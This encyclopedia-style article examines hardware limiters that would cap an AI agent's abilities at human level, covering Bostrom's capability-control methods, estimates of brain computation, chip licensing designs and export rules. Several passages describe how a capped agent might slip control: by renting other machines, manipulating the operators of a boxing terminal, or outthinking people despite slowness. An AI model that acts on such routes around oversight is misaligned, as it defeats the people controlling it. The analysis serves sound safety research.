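# Hardware limits on the abilities of artificial agents: a temporary safeguard and how it fails

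## What is a hardware capability limiter?

A hardware capability limiter is a device, built into or fixed to the machine that an artificial agent runs on, that keeps the agent's abilities below a set ceiling regardless of the agent's goals. The usual ceiling is human-level performance, though writers differ on which person, which tasks and what speed. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. No one can yet guarantee that a highly capable agent will have the goals its makers intended. Keeping the machine too weak to support such an agent would reduce the danger while researchers work on that problem. The limiter is therefore best understood as a temporary measure, meant to hold only until a lasting one is ready.

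*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes limiting an agent's memory and operations per second to human levels. Understanding what the machine is doing helps clarify what such limits would and wouldn't do.

### The agent and its machine

An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions rather than only answering questions. For example, a program acts as an agent when it opens an airline's site, compares the fares and pays for a seat, but not when it only explains how to book a flight. A summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, divides a typical AI system into a sensor, which takes in information, a processor, which transforms it, and an actuator, which acts on the world. The action can be as small as showing a line of text or as large as trading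 on a stock exchange. A hardware capability limiter works on the processor.

In current systems the processor is a set of AI chips, which are made for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is one example. These chips do enormous amounts of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a chip does per second. "Compute" means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system.

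Training uses data to build a model, which is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Running the model, or inference, means using that finished list to produce answers or actions. Training takes far more computation. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters. For each word or piece of a word it produces, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak, with numbers stored in 16 bits, so on arithmetic alone it could produce 5,000 word-pieces a second. Training, by a common rule of thumb, takes six operations per parameter for every word-piece in the training data. For ten trillion word-pieces, that is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 190 years at that rate. Developers therefore train on thousands of chips at once, and can afterwards run a copy of the model on a handful.

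Memory, which holds the numbers the machine is working on, sets a different kind of limit. At two bytes each, the imaginary model's parameters take up 200 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs three chips just to fit.

The two obvious things for a limiter to restrict are the rate of arithmetic and the size of the memory. Slower arithmetic makes an agent slower, and less memory can prevent larger models from running at all. Neither restriction undoes training, because whatever the model learned on the big cluster is stored in the parameters that are copied to the limited machine.

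### Bostrom's four kinds of capability control

Bostrom's book supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. He sorted the ways builders could keep control of an AI system cleverer than they are into two families. Capability control, in the wording of EA Forum's *Capability control method*, restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection restricts what it wants to do. He further divided capability control into confinement, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

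Confinement, which Bostrom called "boxing", limits the agent's contact with the world. Physical confinement removes robot arms and similar equipment, and encloses the machine in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Informational confinement cuts the internet connection and, in the extreme case, leaves only a text terminal on which the system may answer yes or no. According to IEET's summary, Bostrom doubted that informational confinement would work, because someone has to operate the terminal, and people can be manipulated.

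Incentive methods arrange the agent's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest. One version has the agent live among people or other agents who punish bad behaviour. Another gives it a built-in desire for secret number sequences, called "reward tokens", which its operators hand out for good conduct. Bostrom gave figures for this second scheme, which IEET quotes. The first token is worth 99% of all the satisfaction that the agent could ever have, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating carries less than 1%. If losing a token also ends the supply, an agent that misbehaves can expect at most 0.98 of the maximum, while one that cooperates can expect slightly more, over 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. The same calculation applies to every later token. But the scheme depends on the agent believing that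 its operators will hand over the tokens, and Bostrom thought it might well doubt them.

In stunting, the builders hamper the system itself by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or restricting the information that reaches it. Finally, tripwires are tests that shut the system down if it tries to get out, suddenly becomes much more skilled, or shows a suspicious change in its internal workings.

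A hardware capability limiter is a form of stunting that uses slow hardware and a small memory but omits the restriction on information. That may be an advantage, because Bostrom raised a strong objection to restricting information that does not apply to slow processors. A very intelligent system that knows only peptide chemistry might still infer a great deal about the people who collected the facts and the instruments they used.

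His other objection applies directly to the limiter. A system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, and one stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome the handicap. A "human level" limit aims between the two, and it's not obvious that there is enough room between them. An AI system also has many abilities, which needn't rise and fall together. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to this part of the book, drew a discussion of whether that makes stunting easier or harder. One participant compared the problem to drugs, saying that stimulants act unevenly on a mind with many parts, whereas a sedative slows all of it, so the safest thing to restrict would be a channel that every part depends on. A limit on chip speed works somewhat like the sedative. It slows the arithmetic behind a chemistry problem and the arithmetic behind small talk by the same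 factor. But the slowed agent probably won't end up near human level at both, because it wasn't equally good at both to begin with.

In Bostrom's scheme, the limiter is most similar to the tripwire that tests ability. Such a tripwire measures what the agent can do and acts when the result gets too close to a dangerous level, so its makers need good tests and an agent that tries its best on them. The limiter needs no tests while it operates, but its makers must work out in advance a reliable way to estimate abilities from hardware quantities.

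### Off-switches, confinement and alignment training

People easily confuse the limiter with other safeguards, especially the off-switch. An off-switch stops the agent, but the agent keeps all its abilities until someone uses the switch, so someone has to notice trouble in time. The science writer Brian Clegg, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, thought that Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, at the power station if necessary. His point is fair for an agent whose misconduct is visible and whose location is known. A limiter works even when nobody is watching, and it lets the agent remain useful. But the agent can still do as much harm as a human-level agent is capable of, which is a lot if humans are any guide, so an operator would probably want both safeguards.

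Confinement and limitation are also separate. An agent can be cut off from all communication and still be as intelligent as its builders can make it, while a limited agent can have full internet access and be no more intelligent than a person. In practice, a limiter depends on some confinement, because a ceiling on one machine does little to restrict an agent that can rent another. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledged this weakness.

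Alignment training belongs to Bostrom's other family, motivation selection. Developers adjust a model's parameters until it behaves as they intend, hoping that it has acquired the right goals and will keep them in situations the training never covered. The limiter is a safeguard in case that doesn't happen. It would restrict well-meaning and hostile agents equally. This is its main attraction but also a drawback, because the operator of a well-meaning agent loses useful work and gets nothing in return.

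### Why hardware

A ceiling written into the agent's software would be cheaper and far easier to adjust than a hardware limit, but it looks fragile. Anyone with a copy of the agent could remove the ceiling, and one unrestricted copy can become a thousand by the end of the day. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* counts easy, fast and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, "provided computer hardware is available". *Superintelligence 5*, the reading guide to an earlier part of Bostrom's book, adds that people could edit a digital mind cheaply and without damaging it. A hardware limiter relies on the need for available hardware, since every copy must run on a machine and machines can't be copied the way software can.

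There is also very little code to guard. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* offers the guess that 64 kibibytes of machine code, less than a small photograph, would be more than enough for a program that trains and runs a transformer, the type of model behind current chatbots. That figure covers only the program, and the data and trained parameters are vastly bigger. If the guess is roughly right, policing code could not keep dangerous programs scarce, so the paper considers whether any computer is small and slow enough that people could feel fairly safe running such programs on it.

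Unlike code, chips are physical objects that sit in one place, and officials can count them by their computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a rule that does this, which the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to export covered chips for a data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set total of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s. Few firms make the leading chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, names Nvidia, Intel and AMD as the American companies best placed to develop security functions for them. A government that wanted a limiter in most new AI chips would have to persuade or compel only a few companies, whereas a rule about software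 has to reach everyone with a copy.

AI chips can be counted, but CNAS wrote that neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip once it had left the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This weakens any scheme that depends on tracking where chips go, but it strengthens the case for building the limit into the chip, since a built-in limit goes wherever the chip goes, at least until somebody defeats it.

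The drawback of a hardware limit is that it restricts an agent's abilities only indirectly. A chip can count operations and bytes, but it can't measure intelligence or distinguish a multiplication in a weather forecast from one in an agent's plan.

### Does anyone use one?

There is no public evidence that anyone currently uses a device that caps an agent's abilities at human level, though a company could be running one privately. Existing hardware controls have other purposes.

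CNAS lists several "hardware-enabled mechanisms", functions built into a chip or its housing that report on or restrict how the chip is used. An iPhone contains hardware that keeps unauthorised applications off the phone. Google uses a similar technique to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games rely on a security chip to catch cheats. These mechanisms check whether software has permission to run or whether someone has tampered with it, regardless of how clever the software is. In December 2024, CNAS found that no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorised person from using an exported AI chip. The nearest thing to an official request for a limiter dates from October 2023, when the Commerce Department invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models "with capabilities of concern". That request concerned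 what foreign buyers might train, not whether a model reached human level.

The export rule of November 2026 is a kind of ceiling, but it relies on lawyers and licences for enforcement rather than on a device. It also doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability. At peak speed, 750 H100s could finish the imaginary training run described above in about three months.

Congress has been working on something closer to a device, the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms for exported AI chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, under which the mechanism must allow "reliable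 verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Periodic inspections of the buyer's premises could count as such a mechanism. A chip could fully comply with the act without limiting the abilities of the agents it runs.

Even the feasibility of tracking a chip's location is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could do the tracking. The dispute may therefore have more to do with lobbying than with engineering. Even if chips can be tracked, a limiter would have to do much more than show which country a chip is in.

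Most current proposals to limit ability itself rely on promises. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to commit to common limits on how capable new models may become. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* mentions no device to enforce them.

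## What would it mean to cap a machine at human level?

A hardware cap has to be set in numbers, such as bytes of memory and operations per second. Trazzi and Yampolskiy tried to derive theirs from the human brain. They went through the parts of a computer and asked how much each would have to be reduced for a machine with general intelligence to be no more capable than an average person. They gave figures for some of the limits but only a principle for others.

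### The 2018 design, limit by limit

Storage gets the most attention. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and each has around 5,000 synapses, the junctions where signals pass from one neuron to the next. That makes 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. At one bit apiece, the brain could hold at most about 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. This is a loose figure, because nobody knows how synapses store information and some may hold several bits. (The paper prices that much disk space at $50,000 in 2017, which seems to confuse bits with bytes. At the quoted price per gigabyte it comes to about $6,000.)

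Trazzi and Yampolskiy don't want the machine to have anything like that much, since an agent might organise its knowledge far more compactly than a brain does. They call anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe, on the grounds that the compressed text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 12, and an agent with an encyclopedia permanently in memory would be superhuman in what it knows. By that standard, so is anyone with a phone. (Small language models now fit under the same ceiling.)

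They would prefer about 10 megabits, a figure they attribute to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. But the passage they quote doesn't support the figure. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if the test needed more than 10⁹ bits, and that 10⁷ bits, or 10 megabits, was practicable with the techniques of his day. The smaller number describes what engineers could build in 1950 rather than what a machine would need to pass the test.

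People take in far more than 10 megabits just by looking round a room. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reply that recognising things requires very little of this information, since a picture of 75 by 50 pixels is enough to identify George W. Bush. A separate visual unit could shrink each image before the agent processed it.

For working memory, they start from the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two. Their machine's short-term store would hold two or three pointers, which are 64-bit addresses of items in the long-term store. They don't explain why they chose two or three rather than seven. Either choice would limit the short-term store to a few hundred bits.

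The agent should also fetch information more slowly than a person remembers things. An ordinary computer of the time read about 10 gigabytes a second from working memory and 100 megabytes a second from a hard disk, and both rates would have to come down. It is unclear how far, because nobody has a clear estimate of how much information a brain retrieves per second.

Another way to cap the machine is to delay it deliberately. People need up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, so the machine would wait about as long, perhaps longer for bigger or busier images. For decisions, Trazzi and Yampolskiy borrow Hick's law, a finding from the 1950s that the time people take to choose rises linearly with the information in the choice. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so the delay this rule adds would be three times as long for eight options (three bits) as for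 two (one bit).

The brain is a poor guide for capping clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor ticks about two billion times, so a naive limit would slow the clock ten-million-fold. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reject that limit because the brain makes up for its slow parts by using enormous numbers of them at once. A conventional processor at 10 ticks a second, a typical frequency for brain rhythms, would have to do 10¹⁴ operations per tick to reach 10¹⁵ a second, and might never manage human-level intelligence in real time. They suggest measuring more precisely how often the brain refreshes its activity, or building the agent on brain-like hardware, but neither suggestion gives chip-makers a specific clock speed.

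The remaining limit is on operations per second, the one closest to something a real chip could enforce. Trazzi and Yampolskiy start from 10¹⁷ operations per second, which Bostrom (1998) gave as a maximum for the brain in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* They then set that figure aside, because an agent with such small storage and such slow access to it could never work that fast.

They also make two concessions that matter more than any of the figures. The first is that evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and it may not do them efficiently. A better-designed machine could therefore outdo a person while using fewer operations, and a cap copied from the brain would be too high even if the figure for the brain were exactly right. The second is that a machine that thinks no faster than a person may still think better.

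They deal with better thinking through software, mainly by banning self-modification and building in a set of human biases. They think the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things will take, would keep the agent from planning a successful takeover. This looks weak, because people with the same habit have carried out plenty of coups. The authors themselves warn that some of the biases can lead to irrational behaviour. They also assume that an agent of human ability couldn't talk people into changing its code.

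The whole list fits only machines built from neural networks that emulate the parts of the brain, which is how Trazzi and Yampolskiy assumed general AI would be built. They acknowledged that limits this tight might prevent any general intelligence from running. Two years later, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) published a shorter version, *Artificial Stupidity*, with the same hardware limits. They asked data scientists to collect standardised measurements of what people can and can't do, and wrote that no such data existed for many tasks.

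### How much computing does a brain do?

The oldest of the well-known estimates starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did something similar. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole. (The 2018 design misprints this figure as 100 million, a millionfold error that the 2020 version corrects. Anyone who had built a limiter from the misprint would have got a very safe machine.)

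Bostrom counted signals instead. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to have a lot of redundancy, with large groups of neurons firing together so that their signal can be detected over the noise.

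The most thorough treatment is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy. He found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. The plausible range is equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 chip and a hundred H100s.

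Much of the thousandfold gap between Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates could come from the rate at which they assume synapses carry signals. Bostrom assumed that every synapse carries 100 signals a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, preferred a rate between one signal a second and one every ten seconds. Using those rates in Bostrom's calculation, with everything else unchanged, lowers the result to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵, most of the way down to Moravec's estimate.

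The remaining differences depend on how much of the brain's biology a machine would have to reproduce. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for each signal that reaches a synapse, which would cover fairly simple models of what the signal does to the next neuron. Someone who thinks the chemistry matters would allow far more. Carlsmith also cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that tracks individual molecules.

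The retina has also become harder to use as a yardstick, because it does more than detect edges. For instance, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Carlsmith scaled up from modern neural networks that predict the retina's output and got 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he put little weight on the result.

Experiments can't yet settle which details matter. Biologists have had a map of the connections between all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

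A further problem for a limiter's maker is that Carlsmith was answering a different question. He estimated how much computing would be enough to match a brain, whereas a limiter needs an amount too small to surpass one. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a bridge. Studying an old bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but it won't show how few a cleverer engineer would need. Similarly, a cap based on the brain may be higher than the minimum needed to match one. If it is, a more efficiently designed machine could surpass a human while staying under the cap.

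Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain's figure would be near the true minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith didn't investigate this, but it would be worth investigating.

Even an agreed cap in FLOP/s wouldn't limit every machine equally. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* proposes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a "very conservative upper bound" on what general AI requires, which is about what a single gaming graphics card can do. A commenter objected that the card reaches such speeds only when it multiplies large, densely filled tables of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, with most synapses silent at any moment, and graphics cards are much worse at that sort of work. If the commenter is right, a cap in FLOP/s would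 be stricter for brain-like software than for software better suited to the chips.

### What a brain-sized cap would allow

Suppose a limiter holds a machine to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the agent on it is a present-day language model. The cost is again about two FLOP per parameter for each word-piece, or token. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any given token, so only those active parameters count. One example is Mistral Large 3. It has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The sum is then:

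2 × 41 billion = 8.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

10¹⁵ ÷ (8.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 12,000 tokens per second

If people speak at about five tokens a second (an assumption, but it can't be off by much), the "brain-sized" machine produces language about 2,400 times as fast as people speak. A cap of about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s would slow it to speaking pace. With a slightly larger model, of 50 billion active parameters, the machine would produce 10,000 tokens a second, or 2,000 times the pace of speech, and the cap would have to be 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

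Two reasonable readings of "human level" are as much computing as a brain does and as much language as a person produces, and they differ by a factor of a couple of thousand. This is partly because a brain also handles vision, walking and balance, but a gap is also what one would expect from Trazzi and Yampolskiy's concession about efficiency.

The calculation assumes that the chip spends every moment on arithmetic, which real chips don't. Before it can multiply by a parameter, it has to read that parameter from memory. For the simple case of a model that uses all its parameters and runs on a single chip, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the time to produce one token in every conversation that the chip is handling:

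time = the larger of (p × N) / B and (2 × N × b) / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one takes up, B the bytes per second that the memory delivers, b the number of conversations and C the chip's FLOP/s. The left-hand term is the time spent reading and the right-hand term is the time spent on arithmetic. Suppose the model has 41 billion parameters at two bytes each, and the memory delivers 3 terabytes a second. Reading the parameters takes 27 milliseconds, so a single conversation gets about 37 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. That is seven times the pace of speech rather than 2,400 times. To use all of its 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chip has to carry on about 330 conversations at once, because one reading of the parameters can serve all of them. (A mixture of experts does worse than this, since different conversations call on different parameters.)

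Under a brain-sized cap, the machine would therefore be more like a few hundred people talking rather fast than one person thinking at enormous speed. A limiter should probably restrict memory speed as well as arithmetic, because memory speed determines how fast any one copy of the agent can go, and arithmetic determines how much all the copies can do together.

Speaking pace isn't a clean definition of human level either, because many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. At five tokens a second, an agent that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly 17 minutes to reply, and a person would answer many questions much faster than that.

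### Faster, more numerous, better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could exceed ours, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy used his definitions to work out what their limits would miss. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

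A hardware cap works best against speed. A limiter set to five tokens a second holds the agent to that rate, even if it could run faster on a better machine.

The cap only partly guards against collective superintelligence, because it limits how many copies of an agent can share one machine but not the number of machines. A thousand machines running at speaking pace amount to an organisation of a thousand people. Bostrom didn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". That may be less true of a thousand copies of one program, which share the same training and can pass each other messages all day. A human-level cap on each machine therefore has to be combined with a cap on the total number of machines, which requires someone to count them.

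Hardware limits do less to control the quality of a machine's thinking. A memory limit helps somewhat because it rules out the largest models, and larger models tend to be more capable. Slowing the arithmetic does almost nothing to the content of the answers. By Bostrom's wording, a machine slower than a person wouldn't qualify as a quality superintelligence, but it could still outthink people, just as a grandmaster who plays by post and takes three days over each move will still beat an amateur. Slowness does give people time to examine a plan before the agent carries it out, but this helps only if they can tell a good plan from a harmful one.

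### From the Commodore 64 to the supercomputer

Another way to set the cap, without reference to the brain, is to ask which existing computers are too weak to be dangerous. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a LessWrong forum post from about 2023, ranks five machines by how safe it would be to run an unknown program on them.

| Machine | Memory | FLOP/s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KB | 25 thousand | Almost certainly safe |
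| Cray-1 (1975 supercomputer) | 8 MB | 160 million | Probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B (hobby computer) | 4 GB | 13.5 billion | Unknown |
| IBM's Watson (2011) | 16 TB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous |
| Top-10 supercomputer | 1,000 TB | 60 quadrillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

The argument for the Commodore 64 is the most careful. The author reasons that an AI would have to manipulate people, the physical world or other computers to get out of control. Manipulating people takes fluent language, and a typical vocabulary of 20,000 words wouldn't fit uncompressed in 64 kilobytes, even without definitions. Manipulating the physical world takes some ability to simulate it, and the before and after states of a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of points wouldn't fit either. The argument doesn't rule out manipulating other computers, since computer viruses are small and have spread for decades, so its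 conclusion applies only to a machine with no network connection.

At the high end, the author starts from an estimate that 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) would emulate a brain, and argues that a machine with three times as much could run something more efficient and become much more intelligent than a person. The author's verdict on Watson is based on LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the author considered close to general intelligence. Training LaMDA on a machine of Watson's speed would have taken well over a century. The author calculated less than a year, having mistaken the speed of one of Google's 1,024 chips for the speed of all of them. Watson could in theory have run the finished chatbot, whose 137 billion parameters would have fitted easily in its memory.

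The reasoning for the Cray-1 is weaker. Programmers have had that much computing power for half a century, and on their desks since the late 1990s, without producing general AI. But by the post's own account, people had also had machines in the dangerous class for over a decade without producing it. They may have lacked the right program rather than the hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has guessed that a 1995 home computer could run human-level AI if people wrote the software well enough, and that a 286, a 1980s processor, could do so if a superintelligence wrote it. If he is right, the "probably safe" limit is too high.

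The speed rated almost certainly dangerous is 2.4 trillion times the speed rated almost certainly safe. The "probably dangerous" speed is 500,000 times the "probably safe" one. The speaking-pace cap of 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about 30 times the speed of a Raspberry Pi, falls between those last two speeds, and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is well above Watson's speed. The post also recommends setting any legal limit at least a thousand times below the believed danger line, because people can link small computers into large ones. If the danger line is Watson's speed, the limit would be at most 80 billion FLOP/s, about the speed of six Raspberry Pis.

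*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a later post by the same author, gives a lower estimate, that a current high-end personal computer, or something weaker, can probably run general AI. To narrow the range, the ranking post suggests experiments on safer problems, such as measuring how little memory and speed a program needs to play chess or Go at expert level. The results would at least be better grounded than a guess, though the minimum for chess may be a poor guide to the minimum for persuasion.

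The post also claims that the same program would be roughly a million times smarter on Watson than on a Cray-1. The program would run about half a million times faster, but whether it would be any smarter depends on how it used the extra computation, which a ranking of machines by speed doesn't measure.

### Human level at what?

All these estimates treat human ability as a single level that a machine is either above or below. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) describes a hypothetical test in which a new AI is asked to multiply 317 by 913 and memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and its makers explain that it is a human-level AI and that most people can't do those things either.

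If a person with pencil and paper needs a minute for that multiplication, a chip limited to human level at arithmetic would do one operation a minute. Mistral Large 3 would take about 156,000 years to produce a single token on that chip. No language model can be at human level in both arithmetic and conversation on the same chip, because it needs billions of multiplications to converse.

Yampolskiy quotes Moravec's image of human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skill on the peaks. Computers are a rising flood, which Moravec expected in 1998 to cover the peaks within another half-century. Machine abilities are still uneven in 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, the product page for a model released in October, claims native fluency in more than 160 languages,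 far more than any person speaks, and room for a million tokens of text at once. But the model can't tie a shoelace without a robot and a good deal of other software.

Slowing such a model to speaking pace wouldn't bring it down to human level. At five tokens a second, it would need about 55 hours to read a million tokens, roughly as long as a person would take to read the same amount in novels. But it could then work from the entire text, while Miller's subjects could hold about seven things in mind.

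People also differ in ability. Yampolskiy points out that only a tiny fraction of them can do research in quantum physics, so capping a machine at the level of the average person would be different from capping it at the level of the best physicist. The gap between those levels may not be large compared with the range machines cover. In Go, according to Trazzi and Yampolskiy, AI went from strong amateur to better than any professional within months. A limiter meant to keep a machine at human level in a game like that would have to hit a narrow range, and the estimates of the brain's computing power that would guide it are uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

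Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that completely specifying what people can do, task by task, so that an agent could be held to it, would be as hard as building human-level AI. The specification would have to cover which questions a person could answer in a given time and what the person would probably reply, and a system with that information could pass the Turing test. They therefore settled for rough limits on memory and speed.

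Even a rough cap has to protect against particular dangers, so it should probably be set by whichever dangerous skill the agent is best at, such as breaking into computers, rather than by the average of its abilities. Yampolskiy writes that an AI doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, only better than people in "a few strategic domains". Setting the cap this way means accepting whatever level the agent's other abilities fall to. If the agent is far better at the dangerous skill than at ordinary work, the cap that makes it safe will also make it bad at that work, and its operator will have a reason to want the cap raised.

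## How could a chip enforce the cap?

If operators have a reason to want a cap raised, the cap must be somewhere they can't easily change it. Researchers have proposed four main ways to build one into an AI chip or its housing: a speed limit set at the factory, a budget of operations that someone else must renew, a restriction on how many chips can work together, and a second processor that checks the work of the first. They designed nearly all of these to stop unlicensed training or make smuggled chips useless, and one that works well for those purposes may still be poor at limiting an agent to human-level abilities.

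### A limit fixed at manufacture

The simplest limiter is a slower chip. The manufacturer leaves out some of the arithmetic units, narrows the connection to memory, or restricts the precision of the numbers the chip can handle. This limit requires no measurement while the chip is running, because the extra capacity doesn't exist. Nvidia has sold chips for export that were reduced in roughly this way.

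A fixed limit suits the brain-sized and speaking-pace caps because both are rates. A chip built for 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, the speaking-pace cap, would run no faster than that, whoever owned it. But nobody could adjust the chip after the sale if the cap turned out to be too strict or too loose. Also, 2,500 such chips together can do as much arithmetic per second as one H100.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing international limits on AI. Only two included restrictions on a chip's speed or precision, while five included restrictions on the connections between chips. Limits on the chip itself may be rarer for commercial reasons, since a permanently slow chip slows a hospital's work as much as a rogue laboratory's.

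### A licensed budget of operations

Offline licensing works like a prepaid electricity meter. The chip can do a set amount of work, then stops until the operator obtains another allowance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software built into a device.

The licence is a small file that gives the identity of one chip, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip stores a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. The design then works as follows:

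1. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure and that the signature is genuine.
3. If there is no valid licence, the chip requests one and does no computing.
4. If the licence passes, the chip records the number in memory that is hard to alter, and adds the allowance to its meter.
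5. Each clock cycle lowers the meter. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The scheme is "offline" because the chip never needs a network connection. An operator could ask for a licence by email and carry the file to the machine. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use.

His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly six days at about two billion cycles a second. An H100 running at peak speed would do 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. The imaginary training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore need about 12,000 of these licences, and a regulator who became worried halfway through could end the run by issuing no more.

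The licence does much less to limit an agent that is already trained. For those six days the chip runs at full speed, so the agent is as capable as it would be on an unrestricted machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes something closer to a real limiter, a licence for a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip might shut down or continue at reduced capacity.

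*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty hardware controls, reports a version from the think tank RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. For an H100, that is about 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain but still 25 times the speaking-pace cap. A regulator that withheld the licence would have a fixed limit that it could lift later. Intel already sells something similar, "Intel On Demand", which lets customers pay to unlock features that their processors already contain.

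Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six, and deployment about a year. A more secure version built into new hardware would take two to four years. He thought the firmware would probably be simpler than the limiter on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it wouldn't have to detect what kind of job the chip was running. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. For instance, it starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it can't return to an older version. Firmware alone offers limited protection against an owner with good equipment and physical access to the chip, although Petrie expected that such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

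### A cap on chips working together

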